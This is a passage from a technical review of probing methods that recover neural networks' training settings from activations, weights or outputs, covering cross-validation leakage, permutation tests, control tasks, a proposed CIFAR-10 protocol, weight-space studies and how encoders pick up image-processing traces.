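A leak is any route by which information about the left-out networks influences the fit. The most obvious one in this field is a shared initialisation. Networks from one seed start with identical weights, so a probe can learn how noise changes that starting point. It may then predict very well for networks from that seed but fail for others. Leaving out whole seeds solves this problem, provided that every seed is trained at every noise strength. If the researcher used one seed for weak noise and another for strong noise, a probe that only identifies the seed will appear to predict the noise.

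#### Choosing the penalty

A second leak occurs when someone tries many penalties and reports the score of the best one. The lowest cross-validated error tends to be lower than the error on new data, because the search partly selects penalties that did well by chance. Varma and Simon (2006) showed this in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, using random data with no difference between the classes. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, stress that an unbiased selection criterion does not prevent this if it varies a lot from sample to sample. With only a few dozen networks, it does vary that much.

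The remedy is nested cross-validation, which has two loops. The outer loop sets aside a network or group of networks. The inner loop runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining networks and picks the penalty with the smallest error. The researcher refits the probe with this penalty on all the remaining networks, and only then uses it to predict the settings of those set aside. The penalty may differ between rounds of the outer loop.

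With 40 networks and 20 candidate penalties, leaving out one network in each loop takes 40 × 39 × 20 = 31,200 fits. A laptop finishes them in seconds because each fit involves a matrix with fewer than 40 rows. A researcher who wants to choose the layer and the number of components by performance can do so in the inner loop too.

#### Components, scaling and the reference

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that preparing the whole dataset before cross-validation can bias the score considerably, in either direction, even when the preparation ignores the labels. Many statisticians had considered this harmless. Moscovich and Rosset examined 20 *Science* articles that used cross-validation, and seven had prepared their data this way. They recommend learning every transformation from the training data alone and then applying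 it unchanged to the left-out data.

In a network-level probe, whether a step leaks depends on how many networks it uses:

- Centring a network's activations over the photographs, dividing by its norm, and calculating its own principal components use only that network. They are safe, because one could do the same with any new classifier.
- Principal components calculated jointly for all networks are a leak, and so is rescaling each column by its spread across networks. The researcher should recalculate both in every round.
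- A reference network chosen beforehand is safe for all networks except itself. If it is also a data point, the other networks' vectors change when one leaves it out properly, because they need a new reference. An extra network that serves only as the reference avoids the complication.
- An average shape of all the networks is a leak if it serves as the reference. One has to average only the networks in the fit, then align the left-out ones to the result.

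Subtracting each column's average across networks is harmless, because the constant in the regression absorbs the shift.

#### The photographs

All these splits divide the networks but use the same images. A result could therefore depend on a few unusual images, especially if the researcher chose the images or the layer after seeing which gave good predictions. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the whole analysis on new images. The probe has to be refitted, because each column of the regression refers to a particular image. Splitting the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two halves is enough for this check. The test on new networks is still needed, since both halves pass through the same networks.

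### Shuffled labels

A permutation test determines how well the same procedure would do without any connection between the representations and the settings. The researcher shuffles the noise strengths among the networks, repeats the whole analysis including the choice of penalty, and records the score. After $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ scored at least as well as the real data, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

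If 4 out of 999 shuffles match the real score, $p$ is 0.005. Five networks with different strengths have only 120 possible orders, including the real one, so an exact test on them cannot give a $p$-value below 1/120, or about 0.008.

The test handles the bias in leave-one-out scores well because the shuffled data have the same bias. For example, if correlations on shuffled data average −0.3, a correlation of 0.2 on the real data is stronger evidence than it would be if they averaged zero.

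The shuffling has to preserve any structure that could produce a good score by itself. If the networks come from several seeds, the strengths should be shuffled only within each seed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for an input-level probe that predicts from a language model's internal state whether transplanting that state succeeds. Transplants succeed more often with states from early positions in the text, so the paper preserves this pattern by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. When labels form related sequences, *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences instead of single labels.

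### Accuracy and activation size as baselines

A tiny p-value only rules out chance. The probe may have detected something that varies with the noise, such as the network's accuracy, which separated the noise levels in *ReSi*. A simple comparison is a regression that uses only each network's accuracy on clean photographs, with the same networks held out. If its average error in predicting the strength is 0.012 and the probe's is 0.011, the ten million activations barely improve the prediction.

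A second baseline uses the norm of the centred activations, $\|CX\|_F$. Alignment removes it, so the probe cannot rely on it directly. But if the norm alone predicts the noise, then a trace of the noise can be detected without alignment or a large regression. Both baselines have just one column, and the comparison is fairer if there are enough networks to fit them well. By Tipton's formula for ordinary regression, a one-column model with evenly spread data must truly explain about 15% of the variation in the settings before we can expect it to predict them better than their average does if there are 20 networks, or 5% if there are 60.

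If the study has many networks, one can make a stricter comparison by running the probe only on those whose accuracies are nearly equal across all noise strengths.

Running the analysis on untrained networks from a single seed is also a quick check for mistakes in the code. Before training, these networks are identical whatever noise they are about to receive, so every prediction should equal the average of the noise strengths in the fit. If the predictions are more accurate than that, the labels have leaked into the data.

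### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) were concerned that a probe might learn a task on its own instead of revealing what a representation contains. They studied input-level probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

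| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the representation. Selectivity and accuracy also rank ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer.

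Control tasks work because words recur. If every network had its own random label, no probe could predict the label of a left-out network, and the control would be just another shuffle. Seeds recur, so a network-level control task can assign a random number to each seed and label all its networks with that number. If the probe predicts these numbers well for single left-out networks, it can recognise seeds. This does no harm in a balanced design, where the seed is unrelated to noise strength, but it makes the real score suspect if some seeds have stronger noise on average. Leaving out whole seeds should lower the control score to chance or below.

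*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone, since the representation may also help the probe learn random tags. In that study, a probe that other tests had shown to be selective reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. A representation that identifies the word makes its random tag much easier to memorise. The same objection applies to seeds, but the control is still useful there because it is meant to test whether the seed is recognisable at all. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly it can encode the labels, and reports that this method needs less probe tuning than selectivity.

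### A protocol

The following plan tests whether a linear probe can decode the strength of the Gaussian noise used in training from a network's representations of clean CIFAR-10 photographs, using networks trained from new seeds. It requires 61 training runs.

1. **Fix the analysis.** Before training, write down the layer, the list of penalties, the main score and the split. Choose six noise strengths from 0 to 0.10 in steps of 0.02.
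2. **Train the networks.** Use ten seeds and train a ResNet-18 from each seed at every strength, with all other settings equal. Train one more network without noise from an eleventh seed, to serve only as the reference. Record each network's accuracy on clean photographs.
3. **Record the representations.** Divide the 10,000 test photographs at random into two halves. Pass the first half through all the networks and store the activations of the chosen layer, along with the norm after centring.
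4. **Align.** Reduce each network's activations to 1,000 principal components calculated from that network alone, centre and rescale them, and rotate them to match the reference. Flatten the result and calculate the inner products between all 60 networks. Everything that follows uses only this table of 3,600 numbers, the accuracies and the norms.
5. **Predict.** Set aside the six networks of one seed. Among the other nine seeds, leave out one at a time to choose the penalty with the smallest squared error. Refit on all 54 networks with that penalty and predict the six strengths. Do this for each of the ten seeds. Every fit contains all strengths equally often, so the training average is always 0.05 and the leave-one-out trap does not arise.
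6. **Score.** Calculate $R^2$ and the average absolute error, and list the errors by seed and by strength. Guessing 0.05 every time gives an average error of 0.03. Errors below 0.01 place a prediction closer to the right strength than to any other on the grid.
7. **Compare.** Repeat step 5 with accuracy as the only column, then with the norm. Count the seeds in which the probe has a smaller error than each baseline. An ordinary t-test on the ten differences would be too optimistic, because the ten fits share most of their networks.
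8. **Shuffle.** Exchange the strengths at random within each seed and repeat steps 5 and 6, 999 times. Calculate the p-value from the scores.
9. **Extrapolate.** Set aside one seed again, but fit only on strengths up to 0.06 in the other nine. Predict the two strongest networks of the seed set aside, and report these errors separately.
10. **Change the photographs, then the architecture.** Repeat steps 3 to 9 on the second half of the test images without altering any choice. If there is compute left for another 60 runs, train the same grid with VGG. Fit the probe on the ResNet-18 networks, choosing the penalty among them alone, and predict the noise in the VGG networks.

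## Reading training choices from weights and outputs

That protocol requires 61 training runs to test a single setting. Researchers who study weights or outputs have trained thousands of much smaller networks, varying many settings at once. Each data point is still a whole network, but it is described by its weights or the probabilities it assigns to labels instead of its hidden activations.

### Statistics of the weights

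Eilertsen and colleagues trained their 16,000 image classifiers on five datasets, with four batch sizes, three optimizers, four ways of choosing the initial weights and four activation functions (the curve a unit applies to its weighted sum). For some of the classifiers, they augmented the training images by shifting, rotating and zooming them, changing their brightness, contrast and colour, and adding Gaussian noise.

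About 3,000 of the networks shared one architecture with 92,868 weights. After the researchers discarded those that had failed to learn, 1,758 remained for fitting and 880 for testing. They summarised each group of weights, such as the biases of one layer, by its mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles. They did the same for the differences between neighbouring weights, for a total of 480 statistics per network. This probe therefore has more examples than features, unlike a probe on activations.

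A linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with the widest possible margin, then predicted each setting from a weighted sum of these statistics. For comparison, the researchers trained deep classifiers on all 92,868 weights. Each classifier had 21 layers and about 11 million weights of its own.

The paper shows the accuracies only as bars, without percentages. The deep classifiers predicted the dataset, augmentation, optimizer, activation function and initialization with fairly high accuracy. Batch size was the hardest to predict. The linear classifiers came close to the deep ones, especially for dataset, optimizer and activation function. Logistic regression on such statistics did no better than guessing, which is odd because it is also a linear classifier. The fitting procedure is a more likely cause than a lack of information.

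The coefficients of the linear classifiers indicate which weights they relied on:

- *Dataset.* The most useful statistics were the extreme differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters. These filters detect edges, and the datasets differ in their edges.
- *Optimizer.* Most of the information came from the biases of the convolutional layers. All biases start at zero, so their final values come entirely from the optimizer's updates, which may be why they are so informative.
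- *Activation function.* The classifiers relied most on the running means that batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training, stores in the later layers. These are averages of activations, so this evidence is partly a record of the network's responses to training images.

A large coefficient shows that one linear classifier relied on a feature, but other features may carry the same information. In a preliminary experiment, Eilertsen and colleagues removed all biases and batch normalization values from the input of their deep classifiers, and accuracy hardly changed. The optimizer must therefore also leave a trace in the filters and weight matrices, although the paper's main text attributes most of the trace to the biases.

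Deep classifiers could predict many training settings well, across different architectures, from 5,000 consecutive weights starting at a random position (on average about 5% of a network). Linear classifiers mostly did poorly with these samples, since they could not tell which layer the statistics came from. Initialization was the easiest setting to recognise, but its trace faded during training, fastest in the first and last layers.

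### How much of this is accuracy?

Some of these predictions may depend on how well a network learned. For CIFAR-10, Eilertsen and colleagues kept every network with a test accuracy above 25%, so their collection includes both good and bad networks. Initialization affected accuracy more than any other setting. A classifier trained on the weights could identify a poor initialization from signs of poor training.

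Such signs exist. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained 120,000 networks with 4,970 weights each, 30,000 on each of four datasets. They then predicted the networks' test accuracy without showing them any images. For networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10, the $R^2$ on held-out networks was as follows:

| Input | Linear model | Decision trees |
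|---|---|---|
| Seven statistics of all weights together | 0.186 | 0.914 |
| All raw weights | 0.662 | 0.970 |
| 56 statistics, separate for each layer | 0.727 | 0.984 |

Nonlinear models can predict a network's accuracy almost perfectly from its weights, but linear models cannot. Eilertsen and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing, but not with a baseline that uses accuracy alone.

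### Linear probes on learned embeddings

Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, predicted the training settings of networks from Unterthiner and colleagues. They first trained a neural network, the encoder, to compress each network's weights into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding. The encoder learned to keep enough information for a second network to reconstruct the weights, and to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same network. It did not receive the training settings as labels.

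One alteration reordered the units, which leaves the network's function unchanged, so each network provides many valid training examples for the encoder with almost no extra computation. In an experiment with networks of 100 weights, adding reordered copies raised the $R^2$ for reconstructing unseen networks from 0.49 to 0.73.

The researchers then fitted linear probes, with a ridge penalty for the numerical settings, and tested them on the 15% of networks they had held out. These are the results for greyscale CIFAR-10:

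| Setting | Measure | Raw weights | Layer statistics | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $R^2$ | 0.274 | 0.323 | 0.447 |
| Penalty on squared weights | $R^2$ | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.280 |
| Dropout rate | $R^2$ | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.338 |
| Share of training data used | $R^2$ | 0.084 | 0.069 | 0.354 |
| Activation function | Accuracy | 88.3% | 80.3% | 90.0% |
| Initialization | Accuracy | 93.5% | 73.3% | 82.6% |
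| Optimizer | Accuracy | 74.0% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The probes did well on choices between a few distinct options and much worse on numerical settings. Even with the embedding, they explained less than half of the variation in learning rate. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) states that weight statistics predicted properties such as hyperparameters very accurately on earlier collections, but this overstates the accuracy for the numerical settings in this table.

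The probe's result for the strength of the penalty on squared weights was weak, whereas Wang and Gong calculated that strength almost exactly from weights and training data. They could assume that training had reached a minimum. The probe had no access to the training data, and Unterthiner and colleagues stopped every run after 86 passes through that data, whether or not it had converged.

The probe is linear, but the encoder that produces the embedding is not, so 0.447 is the result of a non-linear reading of the weights. A linear probe on the raw weights gives 0.274.

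Raw weights were the best predictors of initialization and optimizer, but the probes may have relied on a shortcut. Schürholt and colleagues describe the seed in this collection as fixed, so networks with the same initialization method start from similar weights, which a probe can learn to recognise. When the researchers trained new collections with random seeds, raw weights predicted the initialization much less well.

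The result is even clearer in a collection of the tiny networks trained from a hundred different seeds, where the $R^2$ for the learning rate was −0.05 from raw weights, 0.53 from layer statistics and 0.51 from the embedding. Means and percentiles stay the same when the units are reordered, but a probe on raw weights ties each coefficient to one particular weight, so it depends on their order. These networks did contain information about the learning rate, but a linear probe on unaligned weights did not recover it.

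### Answers to a hundred images

Outputs avoid this problem because training fixes their order. The output for the digit 3 is in the same position in every network that uses the same list of labels. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) used this fixed order to predict twelve attributes of handwritten-digit classifiers.

The researchers gave every network the same 100 ordinary digit images and recorded ten probabilities for each image, or 1,000 numbers per network. These numbers are the flattened representation matrix of the output layer and need no alignment across networks. The predictor was a neural network with two hidden layers, which had done better than linear classifiers in early trials. The researchers fitted it on 5,000 networks and tested it on 1,000 others.

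| Attribute | Chance | All probabilities | Least likely digit | Most likely digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 25.0% | 80.6% | 48.6% | 31.2% |
| Dropout or none | 50.0% | 94.6% | 80.0% | 56.9% |
| Optimizer | 33.3% | 71.8% | 53.6% | 36.1% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 50.4% | 41.9% | 35.3% |
| Amount of training data | 33.3% | 73.8% | 45.9% | 33.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 34.9% | 73.4% | 54.4% | 39.5% |

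The most likely digit is almost useless for predicting training choices, because Oh and colleagues kept only networks with at least 98% accuracy, and nearly all of these choose the same digit for nearly every image. This cutoff also makes differences in the networks' accuracy an unlikely explanation for the good predictions. The networks differ in how they distribute the remaining probability. Even predictions based only on the order of the ten digits, without their probabilities, had an average accuracy of 69.7%.

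Different random sets of images changed the average accuracy by only about one percentage point, and using more than about 500 images improved it little. Accuracy rose with the number of networks and was still improving at 5,000. Oh and colleagues also computed artificial images designed to bring out the differences between networks. These raised the average accuracy to 80.1%, with 79.3% for the optimizer and 54.3% for batch size.

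Because the split between fitting and testing is random, some test cases may contain networks that the predictor has already seen. About a quarter of the collection consists of ensembles, which combine networks with the same settings and different seeds. The members of each ensemble are also in the collection individually, and a random split does not keep them on the same side as the ensemble.

Oh and colleagues also used stricter splits, which avoid this because all members of an ensemble have the same settings. They removed every network with a certain value of one or two settings from the fit, tested on exactly those networks, and scored the predictions of all the *other* attributes. The score is the share of the above-chance accuracy that remains:

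$$\frac{\text{accuracy on the strict split} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy on the random split} - \text{chance}}$$

| Networks in the fit | Networks in the test | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 convolutional layers | 4 convolutional layers | 87.5% |
| 2 or 3 layers each, convolutional and fully connected | 4 layers each | 77.1% |
| Optimizer SGD or Adam | Optimizer RMSprop | 83.0% |
| SGD or Adam, batch size 64 or 128 | RMSprop, batch size 256 | 64.2% |
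| Two quarters of the training data | The other two quarters | 83.5% |
| A quarter of the data | Half or all of the data | 81.7% |

In the hardest case, average accuracy for the ten other attributes drops from 75.9% to about 61%, where chance is 35%, so the predictor still works on networks whose settings its training data only partly covered. These splits do not test it on values missing from that data. The predictor can only choose among values it was fitted on, so it could not predict RMSprop if it was fitted only on networks trained with SGD and Adam.

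Regression might work better for numerical settings. The predictor confused neighbouring values more often than distant ones. For example, it confused two layers with three more often than with four, and batch sizes showed a similar trend. The outputs seem to change gradually with such settings, as hidden activations did with noise strength.

### When the training data is unknown

All these digit classifiers had learned from the same dataset, or parts of it. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the method of Oh and colleagues across different kinds of images. They fitted it to networks trained on cartoons, and it predicted the settings of other networks trained on cartoons with about 80% accuracy. For networks trained on photographs or sketches of the same classes, accuracy was only about 40%, close to the chance level of 39.8%.

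To address this, they fitted the predictor on networks from several datasets and removed the features that identify the dataset. One network converts the outputs into 128 features. For each dataset, another network learns to distinguish that dataset's features from the others, and the first network learns to prevent this. Classifiers then predict nine attributes from the remaining features.

Li and colleagues held out each of three picture datasets and four digit datasets in turn. Average accuracy was between 48.0% and 56.9%, compared with 43.3% to 50.2% for a simpler predictor fitted on the same mixture without the extra step. The method requires knowing which classes the unknown network distinguishes, but not its training data.

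Accuracy was 38.3% to 47.4% for the optimizer and 38.4% to 47.8% for batch size, where chance is 33.3% for both. For networks trained on photographs, batch size was easier to predict than the optimizer, at 47.8% against 40.5%. Which settings can be predicted depends on the data and the training procedure, so the ranking found by Eilertsen and colleagues may not hold elsewhere.

Predictions from weights also transfer imperfectly between datasets. Schürholt and colleagues used weights to predict the generalization gap, the difference between a network's training and test accuracy. The rank correlation between predicted and true gaps was 0.35 to 0.56 within one collection of networks, but −0.04 to 0.39 for networks trained on a different dataset. In their tests of activation-based regression, He and colleagues used only networks trained on CIFAR-10, so that method might also fail if the investigator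 fitted it to networks trained on different images from the network being examined.

### Larger and fine-tuned models

Training thousands of large models from scratch is too expensive, so recent studies often use models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. These models largely keep the pretrained model's unit order, which removes one of the main obstacles to reading training choices from weights.

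A popular method of fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), creates a different obstacle. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns two thin matrices $U$ and $V$, so that the new weights are $W + UV^\top$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(UR)(VR^{-\top})^\top = UV^\top$$

so very different pairs of matrices can describe the same model. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, compared several ways to handle this. One is to rotate $U$ and $V$ to match a reference pair, with the same matrix decomposition that aligns activations. This removes only rotations and reflections, not every possible $R$. Multiplying out $UV^\top$ removes the ambiguity completely but produces far more numbers. Its singular values are few and unambiguous, but they don't change if every entry of $U$ switches sign, which reverses the effect of the fine-tuning.

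Putterman and colleagues trained thousands of such models and predicted, among other things, which data sources a language model had been fine-tuned on. Simple methods that ignore $R$ often worked well for some of their tasks. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) found that the size of the weight change alone was informative about the number of training images. Among versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on one to six images, those trained on fewer images tended to have larger weight changes. Dividing by the norm, as in the alignment of activations, would remove this information.

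Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimated the proportions of different categories in the fine-tuning data of BERT and GPT-2, another language model. They used the weights before and after fine-tuning, and calculated 15 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. At each point, they took sample texts from every category and calculated the direction in which training on each text would move the weights. Let $g$ be the gradient of the error for a text and $v$ the direction from that point to the final weights. The text's score is

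$$\frac{\langle -g, v\rangle}{\|v\|}$$

If sports news made up a large part of the training data, training on sports news should push the weights in the direction they actually moved. A small neural network, fitted on models with known data mixtures, converts the average scores into data proportions.

The estimated proportions were off by an average of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal proportions. The categories were the classes of four text datasets, such as news topics or review ratings. The experiment does not show that the method can separate the sources in the training data of a large commercial model. Huang and colleagues also need samples from the data source and the original model, in addition to the finished weights.

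*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tests whether a classifier can identify the subject area of a model's fine-tuning data when the classifier's training set includes no other models fine-tuned on that dataset. It compares several levels of access, using an evaluation fixed before any models were trained.

Other recent studies still use networks trained from scratch. Kurtenbach and Shamir (2025), in *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research*, trained 10,000 small networks, each to recognise one of ten kinds of object. A simple classifier that treats each weight as separate evidence identified a network's kind of object from its raw weights with 72.0% accuracy (chance is 10%). *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) provides a newer collection of networks, intended partly for predicting hyperparameters. Its own experiment with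 ResNet-18 predicts performance and properties of the error surface from simple weight statistics, and the paper concludes that high precision will require more advanced predictors.

### Weights, activations and outputs compared

| Evidence | Access needed | Networks | Predictor | Effect of unit order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations (He and colleagues) | Activations for clean images | Number not reported | Linear | Alignment needed |
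| Layer statistics (Eilertsen and colleagues) | Weights | 2,638 | Linear | Small or none |
| Embeddings of weights (Schürholt and colleagues) | Weights | About 30,000 per dataset | Linear probe after a non-linear encoder | Reduced by training on reordered copies |
| Output probabilities (Oh and colleagues) | Answers to 100 images | 6,000 | Non-linear | None |

Anyone with the weights can compute the activations and outputs for any available image, so the weights contain at least as much information as the other two, though that information is not necessarily easier to read. Summary statistics solve the problem of unit order by discarding most of the detail. Another solution is to build a predictor whose output stays the same when the units are reordered. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes several such designs, including one in which the researcher specifies which rows and columns of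 different weight matrices must be reordered together.

The numbers of networks are not directly comparable either. He and colleagues varied only the augmentation, while the other three studies varied many settings together, so their predictors had to detect one setting's effect among those of all the others. This is closer to what an investigator with an unknown classifier would face, and it is one reason these studies needed thousands of networks. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists even larger collections, including one with more than 1.7 million entries, but they consist of small networks with two or three layers.

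Among the weight and output studies described here, only Eilertsen and colleagues predicted augmentation, and only whether it was on or off. Their "on" setting combined noise with many other alterations, so the classifier may have detected any of them. The evidence on the strength of one particular augmentation still comes from activations. The 60 networks of the earlier protocol would allow a direct comparison of activations, weights and output probabilities, because the same training runs supply all three. This would only require fitting two more probes on the same splits.

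## Processing of the input image and processing of the training images

He and colleagues gave every network the same clean photographs, so only training could make the responses differ. Researchers who use input-level probes instead keep the network fixed and alter the photographs. These probes predict something about the photograph, but their accuracy also depends on how the network learned, so it can provide indirect evidence about training.

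### Comparing two versions of a photograph

Yan and Huang's probe compares two altered versions of the same image. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 classifiers for ImageNet and altered the images' brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, aspect ratio and scale. They changed the scale by cropping closer to the object or further away from it.

They chose to rank the two versions because a property such as scale has no absolute definition that works for every kind of object. The probe averages each channel's activations over all positions in the image, then computes a weighted sum $f(x)$ of the averages. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the amounts of change in the two versions, the error is

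$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-\mathrm{sgn}(v_i - v_j)\,(f(x_i) - f(x_j))\big)\Big)$$

The error is small when the version with the larger amount gets the higher score. For a score difference of 2, the error is 0.13 if the order is right and 2.13 if it is wrong. Since the score is linear, anything the two versions' activations have in common cancels out of the score difference.

On about 21,000 held-out photographs, the probe on ResNet-18 ranked brightness and contrast perfectly. Its accuracy was 98.3% for saturation, 90.1% for close crops, 80.9% for aspect ratio, 71.6% for hue and 68.8% for wide crops, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear layer on the raw pixels did just as well on brightness and saturation, so the network was not needed for those two properties, but the linear layer reached only 62.0% on contrast and 54.9% on aspect ratio.

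Yan and Huang then fitted the probe to one block of ResNet-18 at a time. The held-out accuracies, in percent, mostly fall in the later blocks:

| Property | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (close crops) | 92.2 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Aspect ratio | 78.7 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 79.1 | 62.8 |
| Hue | 77.5 | 76.6 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 65.8 |

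Yan and Huang interpret this as normalisation, in which the early layers respond to the alteration and the later ones remove its effect. For hue, overfitting probably explains part of the decline, because accuracy on the photographs used for fitting rose from 75.1% in the first block to 82.1% in the last, while held-out accuracy fell. They also concede that a more complex probe might recover the alterations from the deep layers.

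### Compression, resizing and cameras

Ramos and colleagues studied subtler changes, many of them invisible to people. They tested 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Of the 47, 24 were vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and 11 were trained with class labels. The other 12 were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images alone, mostly by matching differently altered versions of the same image.

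The researchers gave each ImageNet photograph a random processing setting and fitted a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding. Because the settings were random, the classifier could not infer them from the content of the photograph. JPEG compression had six settings, sharpening and resizing had three each, and interpolation (the formula that calculates new pixels when an image changes size) had four.

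The best vision-language encoders exceeded 80% accuracy in predicting compression (chance is 17%), sharpening (33%) and resizing (33%). Interpolation was the hardest to predict, though the best encoders were well above chance (25%). Supervised ConvNeXt encoders also did well, and self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

Camera properties are harder to test because nobody can assign them at random. A probe might predict a long lens because the photograph shows a bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected about 356,000 photographs from Flickr, used different photographers for training and testing, and covered most of each image. Accuracy was higher when they covered less, so the content of an image probably does help a probe predict camera properties.

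The original version of the paper reported a large gap between types of encoder on this test. The gap narrowed in a revised version, in which Ramos and colleagues gave all encoders the same crop and covered 95% of it. Every vision-language encoder identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance. No self-supervised encoder passed 30%, but these encoders did best on some other camera properties.

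#### Effects on class predictions

These traces can affect the results people get from an encoder. Ramos and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar embeddings. In one setup, the training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and all other training images had a different one. In another, the training images of the wrong classes had the same compression as the test image.

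In one example using a vision-language ConvNeXt, four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours were of the correct class when all images had the same compression. This rose to eight when only images of the correct class shared the photograph's compression, and fell to two when only images of the wrong classes did. Across the encoders, compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive and self-supervised encoders the least. When compression was random and unrelated to class, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal, so the loss comes mainly from the correlation between compression and class.

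The type of camera had a similar effect. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used a photograph from one camera as a query to find its match from the other. One encoder found nearly every match when the wrong candidates also came from the other type of camera, but fewer than 85% when they came from the same type as the query.

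### Training with and without colour augmentation

Self-supervised encoders are usually trained with heavy augmentation, unlike most vision-language encoders. To test whether this explains the difference in sensitivity, Ramos and colleagues trained four CLIP-style vision transformers on YFCC15M, a collection of captioned photographs. Two started from random weights and two from an encoder already trained on LAION-2B, a much larger collection. They trained one network in each pair with random colour changes, grayscale conversion and blur, and the other without them. All four trained for 32 passes over the data with the same learning rate and weight decay.

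Augmentation greatly reduced how accurately a linear probe could predict how an input image had been processed. It also reduced accuracy for camera properties, but less strongly and consistently. The supplement presents these results as charts without percentages.

In a follow-up, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, give exact figures for a similar comparison. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a standard set of augmentations, then trained it again with colour changes, grayscale and blur added. These are the accuracies in percent:

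| Property predicted | Chance | Standard training | Extra augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 16.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| Resizing | 33.3 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Camera manufacturer | 11.1 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Aperture | 5.9 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Class of the image | 0.1 | 78.2 | 77.3 |

The extra augmentation reduced above-chance accuracy by about a third for compression and resizing, and by about a fifth for the manufacturer. The extra augmentation included neither compression nor resizing, so augmenting with some kinds of processing can affect a network's sensitivity to others. Blur alone noticeably reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera properties.

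A second measure, which the researchers call distraction, fell more sharply. It is the difference in nearest-neighbour accuracy between the setup that favours the correct class and the one that favours the wrong classes. Distraction fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points for compression and from 4.2 to 1.8 for resizing.

### Correlations in the training data

Other parts of training matter besides augmentation. Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders learn to detect processing because doing so helps them predict the class or caption. For example, in a large collection of captioned photographs, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

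They measure such correlations with Cramér's $V$. Let $P(c,l)$ be the share of images with class $c$ and processing setting $l$, and let $m$ be the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller. Then

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\left(\sum_{c,l} \frac{P(c,l)^2}{P(c)\,P(l)} - 1\right)}$$

$V$ is 0 when class and setting are independent, and 1 when each class has a single fixed setting and there are at least as many classes as settings. For compression, $V$ is 0.047 in the usual ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with more classes. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to processing in all four architectures tested. But the two datasets also differ in size and in their classes, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the correlation.

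In the controlled experiment, Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise. If all settings are equally common, substituting these probabilities into the formula gives $V = p$.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 at each of seven values of $p$. At $p = 0$, where all images are recompressed at random, much as in augmentation, a linear probe predicted compression at close to chance, and less accurately than with ordinary ImageNet training. The probe's accuracy and the distraction both rose with $p$. Accuracy for resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture also rose, although the researchers had manipulated only compression. Networks trained with a strong correlation between class and compression were worse at classifying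 ordinary test images, but better at classifying test images with the same correlation. Results were similar for vision transformers and in an experiment that manipulated resizing.

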